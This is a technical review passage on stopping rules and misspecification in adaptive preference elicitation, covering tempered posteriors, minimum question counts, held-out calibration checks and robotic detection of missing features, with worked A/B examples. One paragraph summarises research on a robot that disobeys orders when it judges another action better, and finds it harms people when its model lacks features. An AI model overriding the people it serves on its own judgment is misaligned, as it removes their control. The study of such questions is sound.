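Random queries with a tempered posterior did about as well as queries chosen by the Gibbs information gain. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from how the learner interprets the answers, as Sloman and colleagues found when they varied the assumed noise. The evidence for also tempering the forecast is mixed. At η = 0.6, tempering only the posterior gave larger errors in every condition than tempering both, but at η = 0.2 it gave the smallest error of the three tempered methods when the noise was understated.

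The experiment always used ten queries, so it can't show whether tempering prevents premature stopping. Barlas and colleagues also chose η themselves for each problem and say that designers need a selection method made for experiments that start with no data.

Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, derive tempering from a game. The learner chooses a query, and an imaginary opponent chooses how the answers really arise so that the learner gains as little information as possible. The opponent pays a price λ for each unit of Kullback-Leibler divergence between its choice and the learner's model. The value of a query is then

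V(Q) = min over q of { information gain under q + λ·D(q, model) }

This minimum is Sibson's α-mutual information, with α = λ/(1 + λ). The learner's best response is to update with the likelihood raised to the power α, so α serves as η. A small penalty λ lets the opponent depart further from the model, which makes α small and the learner cautious. α therefore controls both the posterior and the choice of query, which follow from the same worst case. Abdulsamad and colleagues describe the construction of Barlas and colleagues as ad hoc by comparison.

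A stopping rule that uses V(Q) has to subtract the opponent's penalty first. For the A/B learner at even odds, with α at 0.18, the worst respondent is right exactly 60% of the time. The information gain is then 0.03 bits, but V(Q) is 0.13 bits because it also includes the opponent's penalty of 0.10 bits. If a query is worth asking only when it gains more than 0.05 bits, comparing V(Q) with that threshold would make the learner ask this query, even though its worst-case gain is too small.

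Abdulsamad and colleagues tested the method on a regression with heavier-tailed noise than the model assumed, and on a trial that split people between two versions of a product, where success rates varied more than the model allowed. With the best design at each α, tempering reduced the error in the estimates by up to 4% in the regression and 33% in the trial. The untempered intervals contained the true value much less often than their stated level, and smaller values of α brought the rate closer to that level.

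With 100 people in the trial, the two robust criteria often recommended different designs. At α = 0.147, Sibson's measure put everyone in one group, while the Gibbs information gain split them 39 to 61. The average errors were similar, at 0.071 and 0.076, compared with 0.106 without tempering. At α = 0.011 they rose to 0.120 and 0.132, so tempering too strongly was worse than not tempering at all. Putting everyone in one group also gives no direct information about the other group's version, and a preference learner that used Sibson's measure might similarly leave a whole topic out of its questions.

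The theory covers one design at a time. Abdulsamad and colleagues leave planning a sequence of queries and adjusting α as answers arrive to future work. In their approach, the designer sets α beforehand by judging how far to trust the model.

### Tempering, assuming more noise and learning the noise level

A designer could instead lower β, which makes the learner treat mistakes as more likely. In the A/B example this has the same effect as tempering, because the gap between the options is the same size under both hypotheses. The two remedies differ when the strength of the preference is unknown. Suppose someone picks A ten times in a row, and the learner compares "strongly prefers A" with "doesn't care". The odds in favour of a strong preference are about 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. Tempering with η = 0.5 reduces them to 32 to 1. Halving β leaves them at about 1,024 to 1 if the learner can consider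 preferences twice as strong, because doubling the strength offsets halving β.

Learning the noise level adapts to each person, which a fixed η does not. The A/B learner that gives equal prior weight to 60% and 90% accuracy needs five matching answers in a row before it stops, and more if some answers conflict. This is better than tempering when accuracy is the only unknown, but the learner can still stop on the wrong option by chance. At 60% accuracy, 9% of sessions begin with five matching answers, and in 12% of those sessions the answers favor the wrong option, although the learner computes an expected regret of only 1.5.

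A learned noise level also fails when mistakes repeat, because repeated mistakes look like consistency. Tempering can represent this case if η is the effective number of answers divided by the actual number. If the correlation between answers is 0.3, η is 0.27 for ten answers and 0.03 for a hundred. So η has to fall as the session goes on, and any constant value will eventually make the learner too confident. The designer would also need to know the correlation, which can't be estimated from agreement within one session.

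In Grünwald and van Ommen's regression experiment, the learner estimated a single noise level and still failed, because the noise differed from point to point. They also had the learner infer η in the ordinary Bayesian way, in a type of regression where η corresponds to the strength of the prior, but the inferred η didn't temper the posterior nearly enough.

### Errors that one exponent cannot correct

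Tempering multiplies the whole posterior covariance by 1/η, which gives every weight the right uncertainty only if K is the same multiple of J in every direction. Suppose a shopper's answers about price are as consistent as the learner assumes, but the standard deviation of their answers about colour is twice what it assumes. The right η is then 1 for price and 0.25 for colour. At a compromise of 0.5, the 95% intervals have 99% coverage for price and 83% for colour, so the learner asks too many questions about price and too few about colour. A separate η for each kind of query could fix this, but each would need its own data.

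A smaller η also gives the prior more influence, which is harmful if the prior is wrong. In one regression problem studied by Barlas and colleagues, the true coefficients were as large as 10, but the prior put most of its probability within about 2 of zero. After ten observations, tempering at η = 0.4 raised the prediction error from 1.74 to 2.41 with a correct noise model, and from 2.70 to 3.21 with corrupted data. A recommender with a similar prior would be slow to learn a person's unusual tastes.

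When the assumed response curve has the wrong shape, the posterior can concentrate around the wrong value, and widening it helps only while there is little data. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods* includes an example from medicine. An analyst estimates how much a patient's measurements must improve before the patient reports feeling better, and assumes a logistic curve when the real one has a different shape. In the most severe case, the 95% intervals contained the true threshold 73% to 75% of the time with 100 patients, but only 23% to 29% with 400. None of the four ways of choosing η prevented this drop.

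The analyst can instead change the loss, dropping the logistic curve and simply counting the patients who fall on the wrong side of a proposed threshold. With this loss and the resampling method for η, coverage stayed between 96% and 97% in the same case. The intervals were nearly three times as long with 400 patients because this approach assumes less. A learner could use the same loss to find the price at which a buyer stops accepting an offer.

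Changing η or the loss cannot add a hypothesis that the learner lacks. For the passenger who minds only hard braking, the best-fitting weight on slowness is still 1.05. After 100 answers, setting η to 0.25 widens the 95% interval from 0.6–1.5 to 0.15–1.9, which still excludes the true value of zero. When option C is missing from the learner's list, setting η to 0.5 raises the lead required for stopping from two to four, but this reduces the real expected regret only from 51.2 to 50.0. A query about options outside the list could reveal C, but the tempered learner, like the untempered one, gives that query a value of zero.

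## Minimum numbers of questions

A designer who cannot estimate η can instead set a query floor, a minimum number of queries that the learner must ask regardless of its posterior. The floor prevents the learner from stopping after very few answers. Because it depends only on the number of queries, an overconfident posterior cannot override it, and the designer does not need to know how overconfident the posterior is.

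### A floor of ten in the A/B example

When a person's answers are right 60% of the time, the learner that assumes 90% accuracy and stops at a lead of two chooses wrongly in 30.8% of sessions if it has no minimum number of questions. It asks 3.8 questions on average. With a minimum of ten, it first applies its stopping rule after the tenth answer. The probability that the ten answers split evenly is 252 × 0.6⁵ × 0.4⁵, or 20.1%, and the same binomial formula gives the probabilities of the other splits.

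| Split of the first ten answers | Share of sessions | What the learner does | Wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven to three, or more uneven | 43.7% | Stops | 12.5% |
| Six to four | 36.2% | Stops | 30.8% |
| Five to five | 20.1% | Continues to a lead of two | 30.8% |

Overall, the learner chooses wrongly in 0.437 × 12.5% + 0.563 × 30.8% = 22.8% of sessions. An even split adds 3.8 queries on average, so the mean session length is 10 + 0.201 × 3.8 = 10.8 queries.

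Seven extra queries per session therefore remove only about a quarter of the errors. After question ten, the same overconfident stopping rule applies again, and it treats a six-to-four split the same as two matching answers. More than half of all sessions end at a lead of two, where the choice is wrong 30.8% of the time regardless of the number of answers. The ten-question minimum helps only because some sessions have reached a larger lead by the tenth answer.

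Requiring a larger lead uses the person's time better, because it adds queries where the answers conflict.

| Rule | Average queries | Wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| Floor of 10, then a lead of two | 10.8 | 22.8% |
| Lead of three, no floor | 8.1 | 22.9% |
| Floor of 20, then a lead of two | 20.5 | 16.4% |
| Lead of four, no floor | 13.4 | 16.5% |
| Floor of 48, then a lead of two | 48.2 | 7.4% |
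| Lead of ten, no floor | 48.3 | 1.7% |

The floor is also expensive for people who answer reliably. If answers are right 90% of the time, a floor of ten raises the average from 2.4 queries to 10, and lowers the error rate from 1.2% to 0.02%. At 1 unit per query, that loses 6.4 units on a reliable person and gains 1.0 on a person who is right 60% of the time. The floor is worthwhile only if more than about 86% of people are the less reliable kind, whereas tempering with η = 0.5 needed only 22%. (A floor of nine would lead to exactly the same choices with 0.6 fewer queries on average, because a tenth answer cannot overturn a lead of three.)

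A minimum number of questions helps more when the learner can revise its noise level. Without a minimum, the learner that gave 60% accuracy a prior weight of only 1% stopped after two matching answers. If it has to collect ten answers and they split six to four, it computes an expected regret of 8.4 and continues, while the learner with a fixed noise level computes 1.2 and stops.

A minimum of ten questions also lets the designer safely use the first ten answers of each session, rather than only the first two, to estimate how often people contradict themselves, because the stopping rule has not yet selected among sessions. If mistakes are independent and all ten answers concern the same query, fifty earlier users supply 250 pairs of answers instead of 50. If 48% of the pairs disagree, the 95% range for accuracy narrows from 50–78% to 50–70%.

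### Minimum lengths in health questionnaires

Adaptive health questionnaires have long required a minimum number of questions. A common setting in PROMIS and in the NIH Toolbox, a set of tests of emotion, thinking and movement, is at least four questions and at most twelve. *Feasibility of patient-reported outcomes measurement information system (PROMIS) computerized adaptive tests* (Haan, Doomen and colleagues, 2026) describes these limits in routine use at 14 Dutch physiotherapy practices, where patients said the tests were quick to complete. In *Computerized-adaptive testing versus short forms for pediatric inflammatory bowel disease*, the minimum was five and the maximum six, so the stopping rule determined only whether a sixth question was asked.

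The four-item minimum is not always necessary. *Grooming a CAT* (2018) replayed the recorded answers of 417 patients with back pain or depression under rules without it. The new rules ended a test if the first two answers both indicated the best possible health, or if another item had barely improved precision. Tests under these rules used 41.2% fewer items, and scores changed little, especially among patients with worse health. The simulation changed several rules at once, so the reduction cannot be attributed to removing the minimum alone. It also compared short tests with longer ones from the same sessions, so it would not reveal an error common to both.

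*Customizing Computerized Adaptive Test Stopping Rules for Clinical Settings* (Amagai, 2025) kept the minimum number of questions and varied the other stopping rules. It simulated 1,000 tests per rule on NIH Toolbox questions about anger, fear and sadness. The table gives the average test length under each rule and the share of tests with a reliability below 0.85, which Amagai treats as too low.

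| Rule | Items: anger, fear, sadness | Low reliability: anger, fear, sadness |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 12 items, stop at a standard error below 0.3 | 8.3, 7.4, 7.8 | 27%, 32%, 33% |
| 4 to 8 items, stop at a standard error below 0.224 | 8.0, 7.4, 6.9 | 29%, 34%, 36% |
| The same, but also stop if an item improves the standard error by less than 0.01 | 7.1, 6.0, 5.2 | 30%, 36%, 36% |
| Always 4 items | 4, 4, 4 | 43%, 37%, 38% |

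The last row shows the worst that a faulty stopping rule could do with this floor in place, which is to end every test at the fourth item. That would raise the share of tests with low reliability by about five percentage points for fear and sadness, and by 16 points for anger, whose questions are less discriminating. A floor of six would remove most of the increase for anger, because only 31% of six-item anger tests had low reliability. Going on to twelve items lowered that figure only to 29%. Amagai spread the simulated people evenly over a very wide range, so many had almost no symptoms, and the banks contain too few questions that distinguish degrees of good health for a longer minimum to solve the problem.

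A stricter stopping rule can end every test at the minimum number of questions. Luijten, Schalet and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing patient burden of PROMs in healthcare through advanced computerized adaptive testing*, replayed more than 3,000 tests each of anxiety and depressive symptoms, mostly from Dutch children. They ended a test once an item reduced the standard error by less than a threshold, and raised the threshold step by step until everyone received exactly four items, the minimum. At the thresholds they preferred, the average length fell from 10.0 to 5.6 items for anxiety and from 8.1 to 4.8 for depression, and average scores hardly changed. But children who reported no symptoms went from twelve items to four, and their scores shifted by 3.2 and 4.3 points. A difference of about 3 points can matter clinically.

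Some stopping rules need a minimum number of questions even when the model is right. In simulations of an educational test with 157 items, one rule ended the test when no remaining item offered more than a set amount of information, much like the rule of Bıyık and colleagues. Without a minimum, 7% or 11% of simulated people, depending on the threshold, got no usable ability estimate, usually because the test ended after three or four items. Another rule, which stopped when the latest answer had hardly changed the estimate, failed for 2.8% of people. A minimum of nine items cut both failure rates to about 1.8% and made the remaining estimates more accurate. With that minimum and the stricter of two thresholds, the change-in-estimate rule used about 16 items and was nearly as accurate as a rule based on the standard error, which always used at least nine items even without a set minimum.

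These rules fail because they evaluate the whole test by one step. The one-step learner in the A/B example does the same when it correctly assumes 90% accuracy and stops after one answer. A minimum of three questions would cut its wrong choices from 10% to 2.8%.

### How to choose the number

A floor of four works in these questionnaires partly because many of their items offer five graded answers and the developers have calibrated every item. A choice between two options usually says less. Under a logistic model with a discrimination of 1, the number of two-option questions needed for a given standard error is at least

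n = 1 / ( SE² · P·(1 − P) )

where P is the chance of one of the answers. *Computer Adaptive Tests (CAT), Item Selection, Standard Errors and Stopping Rules* tabulates the results. A standard error of 0.5 on the log-odds scale takes 16 perfectly targeted questions, and one of 0.3 takes 45. If the questions are so easy that people answer 80% of them the same way, the first figure rises to 25. A designer could use such a table to set a floor, but the floor would then depend on the response model again. If the true discrimination is half of what the designer assumes, the learner needs four times as many questions.

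Counting free parameters requires fewer assumptions. A learner with six independent weights cannot determine all of them from three choices, however consistent the person is, so the prior determines the rest. The count is only a lower limit because detecting noise takes additional answers. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek's system starts with one more comparison than it needs to link all the options, but it still stopped too early when its guess about noise was optimistic.

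A minimum number of questions can also ensure that a test covers every attribute. *FRIDA*, a screening test for hospital patients, measures four traits and asks between 4 and 25 questions, so its minimum allows one question per trait. *Initial Development of a Multidimensional Computerized Adaptive Test for Intensive Longitudinal Assessment* (McClure, Ammerman and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for monitoring suicide risk that covers 14 domains, so the same approach would give it a minimum of 14. In a pilot with 29 people, most sessions ran to the maximum of 50 questions, so a minimum of 14 would not have lengthened them.

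A designer with data from past respondents can plot error against the number of questions and look for the point where the curve flattens. *Item-saving assessment of self-care performance in children with developmental disabilities* did this for 215 respondents. Average reliability reached 0.9 after nine items and improved only slowly after 14, so the developers made 14 the maximum. A designer could use the same curve to set a minimum. But the measurement model produces the reliability estimates, so if it is overconfident, the curve will flatten too soon. Plotting errors in predicting real choices instead would avoid this.

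Designers can also use past data to set a threshold that changes during the session. *EuleApp©*, a test of early literacy, requires a standard error below 0.387 for the first 49 items and accepts 0.447 from the fiftieth. The A/B learner could similarly require a lead of four before question ten and a lead of two from then on. It would choose wrongly in 23.2% of sessions, nearly the same as with a floor of ten, and would ask 8.9 questions on average, about two fewer. Reliable people would answer only about five questions. But unlike a plain floor, this rule lets a very overconfident posterior end the session early.

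### Which questions to ask before the floor

The learner can reach the minimum by asking the questions it would have chosen anyway. This works well if the learner's only fault is overconfidence, because the extra questions are the ones that best distinguish the hypotheses. If the model has the wrong form, the extra answers add to the same biased sample. In experiments by Sloman and colleagues, choosing questions adaptively under a wrong model led to worse predictions than choosing them at random.

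Random queries drawn from the choices that the person will actually face avoid most of that bias, and some of them will be queries that the learner thinks worthless. For the passenger who minds hard braking, two trajectories with the same speed have zero information gain, since the learner expects a coin toss. The passenger would pick the gentler one 90% of the time. (Such answers can also serve as a test of the model.)

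Random selection, however, is a slow way to cover every attribute. If each query concerned one of 14 attributes at random, the learner would need about 46 queries on average to cover them all, whereas a planned set of coverage questions needs 14. The planned set covers only the attributes the designer has thought of, though.

Unlike tempering, a floor that prescribes particular questions can make the learner ask whether the person would prefer something that isn't on the list, which the A/B learner would otherwise never ask. It can also include a version of the query with pictures, in case the person has misread the labels.

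### When more questions make the answers worse

Setting a minimum number of questions assumes that the tenth answer is as good a guide to the person's preferences as the first. Li, Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues (2022) argue in *The More You Ask, the Less You Get* that it often isn't, because people adapt to a repetitive task by adopting shortcuts that they may not use in real decisions. When that happens, more answers make the estimate more precise but move it towards the wrong value.

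Their first study recorded the mouse movements of 300 people who made 32 choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. People opened 8.9 boxes of information on average for the first question and 4.9 for the last, and increasingly compared the options on a single attribute. Which attribute they compared depended on the display. When delays appeared in hours instead of days, people's attention shifted more towards the delays, and they chose the larger, later sum less often. Their consistency between repeated choices did not fall, so a learner that checked for contradictions would not have detected a problem.

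The next two studies estimated time preferences after each of 20 adaptive questions and checked how well the estimates predicted other outcomes. Among 1,308 people, predictions of 12 other choices about money and delay were best after seven or nine questions, depending on the parameter, and then got worse. Predictions from the discount factor stopped improving after about six questions for self-reported behaviour, such as smoking and flossing, and after about seven for the credit scores of 417 people. Both sets of predictions later appeared to get worse, but the decline was not statistically significant.

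The last study tracked the eyes of 70 people who made 20 choices among four laptops and one separate choice among six. They looked at 77% of the information on the first question and 61% on the last. When the separate choice came at the end, the model gave the chosen laptop an average probability of 69% using the first six answers, and a lower probability when it used more answers. When the separate choice came at the start, the highest average probability was 56%, after three answers.

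The evidence for a plateau is stronger than the evidence for a decline. The significant declines all concern predictions of other choice tasks, not of behaviour in ordinary life. In the adaptive studies, later questions were also harder, because the system offered people options that were closer in value. In the laptop study, everyone answered the same questions in the same order, so the seventh and later questions may have been less useful. People who had just made 20 choices should also still have been using their shortcuts when they made the separate choice, so it is puzzling that their late answers did not predict it well. Li and colleagues point out that this choice had a different format and was far more likely to determine which laptop a participant could win.

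Even so, the objection applies directly to a minimum of ten questions, which goes past every peak they found. Suppose the person in the A/B example is right 60% of the time up to question six, then starts judging by something irrelevant, so that later answers are no better than a coin toss.

| Query floor | Wrong choices if accuracy stays at 60% | Wrong choices if it drops to 50% after question six |
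|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8% | 32.9% |
| Six | 26.4% | 31.7% |
| Ten | 22.8% | 35.5% |

A minimum of ten questions is then worse than no minimum, though a minimum of six still helps slightly. Tempering and requiring a larger lead also prolong sessions, but mainly for people whose answers conflict, while a minimum makes everyone answer the extra questions.

The peaks at six or seven questions depend on how quickly the estimates settle and how repetitive the task is, so they do not set a universal limit. Li and colleagues add that people also develop shortcuts in real life, such as buying the same groceries every week, and later answers might predict these habits better than early ones. They recommend estimating preferences from the first question, then the first two, and so on, to find the number of questions that best predicts behaviour outside the task. A designer could set the minimum at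 or below that number.

They also suggest changing the format, adding breaks or combining several kinds of question to slow adaptation, but did not test these measures. Requiring varied coverage questions would do some of this anyway. A minimum of ten near-identical comparisons is the easiest to program, but it gives people the most opportunity to settle into a shortcut.

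## Held-out validation and other checks on the model

Held-out validation directly tests whether the learner's model describes the person. The learner sets some queries aside, predicts the answers, and compares its predictions with what the person chooses. Tempering and query floors make the learner collect more answers, but they don't test its model.

### How the check works

The designer draws the held-out queries at random from the decisions that the learner will have to make, such as pairs of products that customers really choose between. The learner fits its model to other queries. When it reaches its usual stopping point, it predicts the answer to each held-out query and then asks it. Let pᵢ be the probability that the learner gives to the answer it considers more likely on query i. If the model is right, then on average

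number of correct predictions = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The learner may stop only if the actual number of correct predictions is not clearly lower than the expected number. A logarithmic score is more sensitive than a count because it penalises a wrong prediction made with 99% confidence more heavily than one made with 60%.

The accuracy target for held-out pairs has to come from the model's own probabilities. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a study of language models' preferences, held out 5% of pairs, fitted its model to actively chosen pairs from the rest, and required 85% accuracy on the held-out pairs. All 28 combinations of language model and topic passed. The study uses this threshold only as a sanity check, which is reasonable. But a fitted model whose probabilities implied 97% accuracy would also pass if it predicted only 86% of the held-out pairs correctly, even though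 it made almost five times as many errors as those probabilities implied.

The learner's own queries make a poor test set. A learner that seeks information asks questions whose answers it can't predict, so most of the pᵢ are close to one half, and a good model and a bad one both get about half of them right. Its queries may also come from an unusual part of the range, as when the learner that fitted a straight line to a curve asked only about the two ends, where its line was exactly right. The stopping rule adds another bias. When the A/B learner questions someone whose answers are 60% accurate, 52% of sessions end after two answers that agree, and in those sessions the leading hypothesis fits all the data perfectly. Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison (2026), in *Active Inference with People*, recommend checking a model's predictions while adaptive data arrive, because the data depend on the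 model.

Held-out queries must also differ enough from the fitted ones, because testing a model on near-copies of the fitted queries shows very little about how well it predicts new answers. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps all repetitions of a scenario on the same side of the split. It also holds out whole questionnaires in turn, and in its stricter version removes any fitted question with the same payoffs as a held-out one.

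### Ten held-out questions in the A/B example

The A/B learner assumes 90% accuracy and stops at a lead of two, when it gives the leading option a probability of 98.8%. Suppose it must then ask for ten more comparisons of A and B, and predicts the leading option each time. It expects to be right 0.988 × 0.9 + 0.012 × 0.1 = 89% of the time, or about nine times out of ten. The designer sets an alarm for six or fewer correct predictions. If each prediction is right with probability p, then

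P(alarm) = sum over k = 0, …, 6 of C(10, k)·pᵏ·(1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the ten questions.

| Real accuracy | Leading option | Share of sessions | Chance that a prediction is right | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | right | 69.2% | 60% | 61.8% |
| 60% | wrong | 30.8% | 40% | 94.5% |
| 90% | right | 98.8% | 90% | 1.3% |
| 90% | wrong | 1.2% | 10% | almost 100% |

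For people whose answers are 60% accurate, the alarm therefore sounds in 0.692 × 61.8% + 0.308 × 94.5% = 72% of sessions. When the model and its leading option are both right, the alarm sounds in 1.3% of sessions.

The check takes more questions than the interview. The learner chose to ask an unreliable person 3.8 questions on average and a reliable one 2.4, and the check adds ten in each case. For the reliable person, those ten questions can reduce regret by at most 1.2 units.

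The ten held-out answers are still more useful as a test than as extra data. If the learner added them to its earlier answers and picked the option with more votes, it would choose wrongly for 22.8% of unreliable people, compared with 30.8% before. Among the unreliable people who pass the check, 6% get the wrong option, because a wrong leading option rarely predicts seven answers out of ten. This comparison assumes that the learner has a better way to handle the people who fail the check.

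The designer can trade missed faults against false alarms and length.

| Held-out questions | Alarm at | Unreliable people detected | False alarms when model and leading option are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 or fewer correct | 43% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 6 or fewer | 72% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 7 or fewer | 88% | 7.0% |
| 20 | 14 or fewer | 91% | 1.1% |

Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, builds pass-or-fail tests from the same binomial counts, including one-sided tests that reject only overconfident models. His simulations show that with only ten observations, even a perfect model can look clearly overconfident or clearly cautious by chance.

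A pass is therefore weak evidence that the model is good. Suppose the designer wants to show, at the usual 5% level, that the learner predicts more than 80% of answers correctly. Ten correct predictions out of ten would not be enough, because a learner with exactly 80% accuracy would achieve that 10.7% of the time. The learner would need to make 14 correct predictions in a row.

Posterior predictive checks need no extra questions because they compare the answers the learner already has with answers simulated from its fitted model. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, counts the loops in which film X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, and compares this with the count its fitted model would produce. The A/B learner could raise an alarm when a session goes beyond six answers, which requires three pairs of contradictory answers in a row. Under its model,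 this has a probability of 0.18³, or 0.6%. With a person who is right 60% of the time, it happens in 0.48³, or 11%, of sessions. The check misses the other 89%, which end before enough contradictions accumulate.

### One question from each of many people

A designer with many users can run this check by asking each of them only one extra question. Suppose 100 people each answer one held-out question after the learner has finished. If the model is right, the learner should predict about 89 of the answers correctly. If everyone's answers were only 60% accurate, it would predict only about 54 correctly, because its leading option would often be wrong as well. An alarm set to sound at 81 or fewer correct predictions would almost never miss this problem, and would sound only 1.2% of the time if the model were correct. The designer can also infer the 60% accuracy from the 54 correct predictions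 and correct the noise level for everyone.

Two held-out answers per person can show whether mistakes repeat. In the earlier example, 73% of people never erred and 27% half-misunderstood the query. With one held-out answer each, 88.2% of predictions are right, too close to the expected 89.0% to raise suspicion. With two, both predictions are wrong for 5.5% of people (about 27 in 500), compared with the 2.0% (10 in 500) expected under the model.

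The pooled check is poor at detecting an unusual individual. If five of the 100 people have an accuracy of 60% and the rest match the model, the expected number of correct predictions falls from 89.0 to 87.3, which is well within chance variation. Even with a thousand respondents, the check would usually miss a group that makes up 5% of respondents, yet the learner would choose wrongly for 31% of that group. If one person in five were unreliable, the check on 100 people would flag a problem a little under half the time. A designer could use pooled answers to set the general noise level and keep the ten personal questions for high-stakes decisions.

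In a very large pool, by contrast, a model can fail the test because of an error that hardly affects anyone. With 100,000 respondents, for example, a success rate of 88.5% instead of 89.0% would fail. Valentin proposes stating in advance how much miscalibration is acceptable and testing whether the model exceeds that amount.

### Checking more than once

The operators of a service that gains users every day will want to check the pooled results repeatedly, but an ordinary significance test repeated after every new respondent will eventually reject even a correct model.

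A betting score avoids this. It starts at 1 and changes after each held-out answer:

new score = old score × ( probability under a rival model / probability under the learner's model )

Suppose the rival is a population with 60% accuracy, for which 54% of predictions would be right, compared with 89% under the learner's model. Each correct prediction then multiplies the score by 0.54/0.89, or about 0.6, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.46/0.11, or about 4.2. If the learner's model is right, the average factor is exactly 1. Ville's inequality, which Ao and colleagues also used to support their model-free stopping rule, then limits the chance that the score ever reaches 100 to at most 1%, however often the designer checks it. If the rival is right, the score reaches 100 after 12 to 15 respondents on average.

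*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) applies the same kind of score to economic forecasts. According to the paper, simple multiplication is no longer valid when forecasters make new predictions before they know the outcomes of earlier ones. A shop that tested its predictions against returned goods would face this delay and need an adjusted test.

*When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes a monitor that detects changes in calibration and by design ignores a model that is miscalibrated by a constant amount. A preference learner that has overstated β since its first user would never trigger it.

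The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so a learner could still retake the test until it passes. If the A/B learner could ask up to three sets of ten held-out questions and stop after the first pass, the test would miss 58% of unreliable people, compared with 28% on a single attempt. A failed result should therefore stay on record until the model changes.

### How robots detect a missing feature

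Robotics researchers have built checks for cases where the person cares about something outside the hypothesis space. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that infers a person's preferences from their orders and may disobey when it calculates that another action would serve them better. The robot still did better than one that always obeyed when its model included extra, irrelevant features, but it could do worse when the model was missing features, because it disobeyed too often.

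The check uses the first ten orders. For each one, the robot finds the weights that best explain that order alone and tests whether it would choose the ordered action under those weights. With only one order to explain, it should nearly always choose that action, and it fails to only if no weights make the action the best. Suppose a car can take a slow, a medium or a fast route, and its passenger orders the medium one because it has the gentlest braking. If the car's reward function is a weight times speed, the best route is always the slowest or the fastest, so no weight explains the order. When too many of the ten orders can't be explained, the robot concludes that features are missing and obeys every order from then on.

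In simulations with ten actions per step, this robot earned more reward than a robot without the check when features were missing, and as much when none were. But the check can't work on ordinary preference queries with two options, because if the options differ on any feature, each is the better choice under some set of weights. To use the check, a designer would have to include some queries with more than two options.

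Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, infer β together with the weights. They fix the overall size of the weights, so that a low β can't hide behind large ones. If even the best hypotheses need a low β, the robot has no good explanation of what the person did. For physical corrections, where a person pushes the arm while it moves, they estimate

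β̂ = k / ( 2λ·( ‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖² ) )

In this formula, u is the person's push, u\* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is a constant that sets the penalty on effort. Someone who wants the cup closer to the table pushes straight down, so u and u\* are nearly equal and β̂ is high. Someone who is tilting the cup upright may lower it a little as a side effect. That push is a very inefficient way to lower the cup, so β̂ is low and the robot learns little from it.

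Twelve people tested the method on a real robot arm carrying a cup. When they corrected something the robot had no feature for, estimating β gave significantly lower regret than a fixed β, and participants noticed fewer unwanted changes. When the robot did have the feature, there was no significant difference. The method helps keep the robot from learning the wrong thing from a correction, but it doesn't teach the robot what the person wanted.

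Demonstrations by another group of 12 people revealed two weaknesses. Some participants who moved the cup away from their own body, a distance the robot didn't record, also happened to move it away from a laptop, so the robot inferred with high confidence that they wanted to protect the laptop. Other participants tried to keep the cup close to the table but lowered it gradually, while the robot's formula required lowering it at once. Their demonstrations therefore looked noisy even though the robot had the right feature. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing hypothesis from a wrong noise model. It would assign a low β both to someone whose answers are 60% accurate and to someone with a clear preference that the robot can't represent.

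Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, consider a robot that is wrong about which alternatives the person had. If the person does something the robot believed impossible, the error is obvious, and the robot should return to a safe default. Other errors give no such signal, and in their simulations a robot that considered only some of the person's real alternatives tended to become overconfident. Validation with past purchases can mislead for the same reason. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts because they never noticed the cheaper pack, and so appears to like flashy packaging. A held-out query that shows both packs avoids this problem.

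In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have a robot look for features that it knows about but the person has taught badly. The robot measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. People keep a feature steady if they are paying attention to it, so a large variation means that they either don't care about it or overlooked it. The robot names the doubtful feature and asks for new demonstrations. In a study with 12 people, demonstrations given after this explanation raised the quality of the learned behaviour by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, while further demonstrations without an explanation lowered it by 0.018. The robot always named the right feature in this study, so the study tested the effect of the request but not the robot's ability to detect the feature. The method can only find features that the designer listed.

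### What to do after a failed check

A failed check doesn't identify its cause. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that posterior predictive checks offer little guidance on how to build a better model. Asking some of the held-out queries twice would help find the cause. People who answer carelessly will contradict themselves, while people with a preference the model can't represent will repeat their unexpected answer.

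If the answers are noisy, the learner should assume more noise and keep asking questions. Suppose that after an alarm, the A/B learner switches to assuming 60% accuracy, adds the held-out answers to the others and continues until one option leads by ten. It then chooses wrongly for 2.9% of unreliable people, including those who passed the check, and asks 44 questions on average. A learner with the correct model from the start would choose wrongly for 1.7% and ask 48. More than half of the first learner's errors come from people who passed the check.

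With held-out queries of varying difficulty, the designer can estimate how much noise to add. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) monitors credit models through the calibration slope, which relates the real log odds to the predicted ones. If the learner's weights are right but its β is three times too high, the slope is one third, and multiplying β by the slope corrects it. (SafeBayes, described earlier, also uses predictions to choose η.)

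If the answers are consistent but unexpected, the learner needs a larger model. *GUIDE* (2026), a system that elicits preferences in conversation, can add dimensions to its model during a session. A new dimension must correspond to measured features, cover something the existing ones don't, and be internally coherent. These rules keep out duplicates but don't test whether the new dimension improves predictions. Fresh held-out queries could test that. The rules also exclude anything the system doesn't measure, such as braking in a car that records only speed.

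When the model contains the right feature but has learned it badly, the learner can reset its beliefs about that feature and keep the rest. The robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* does this, so its information-seeking queries concentrate on the doubtful features. In simulations, this improved the reward over ordinary active learning by 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten. But if the robot misdiagnoses a well-taught feature as doubtful, it discards good information and has to use queries to recover it.

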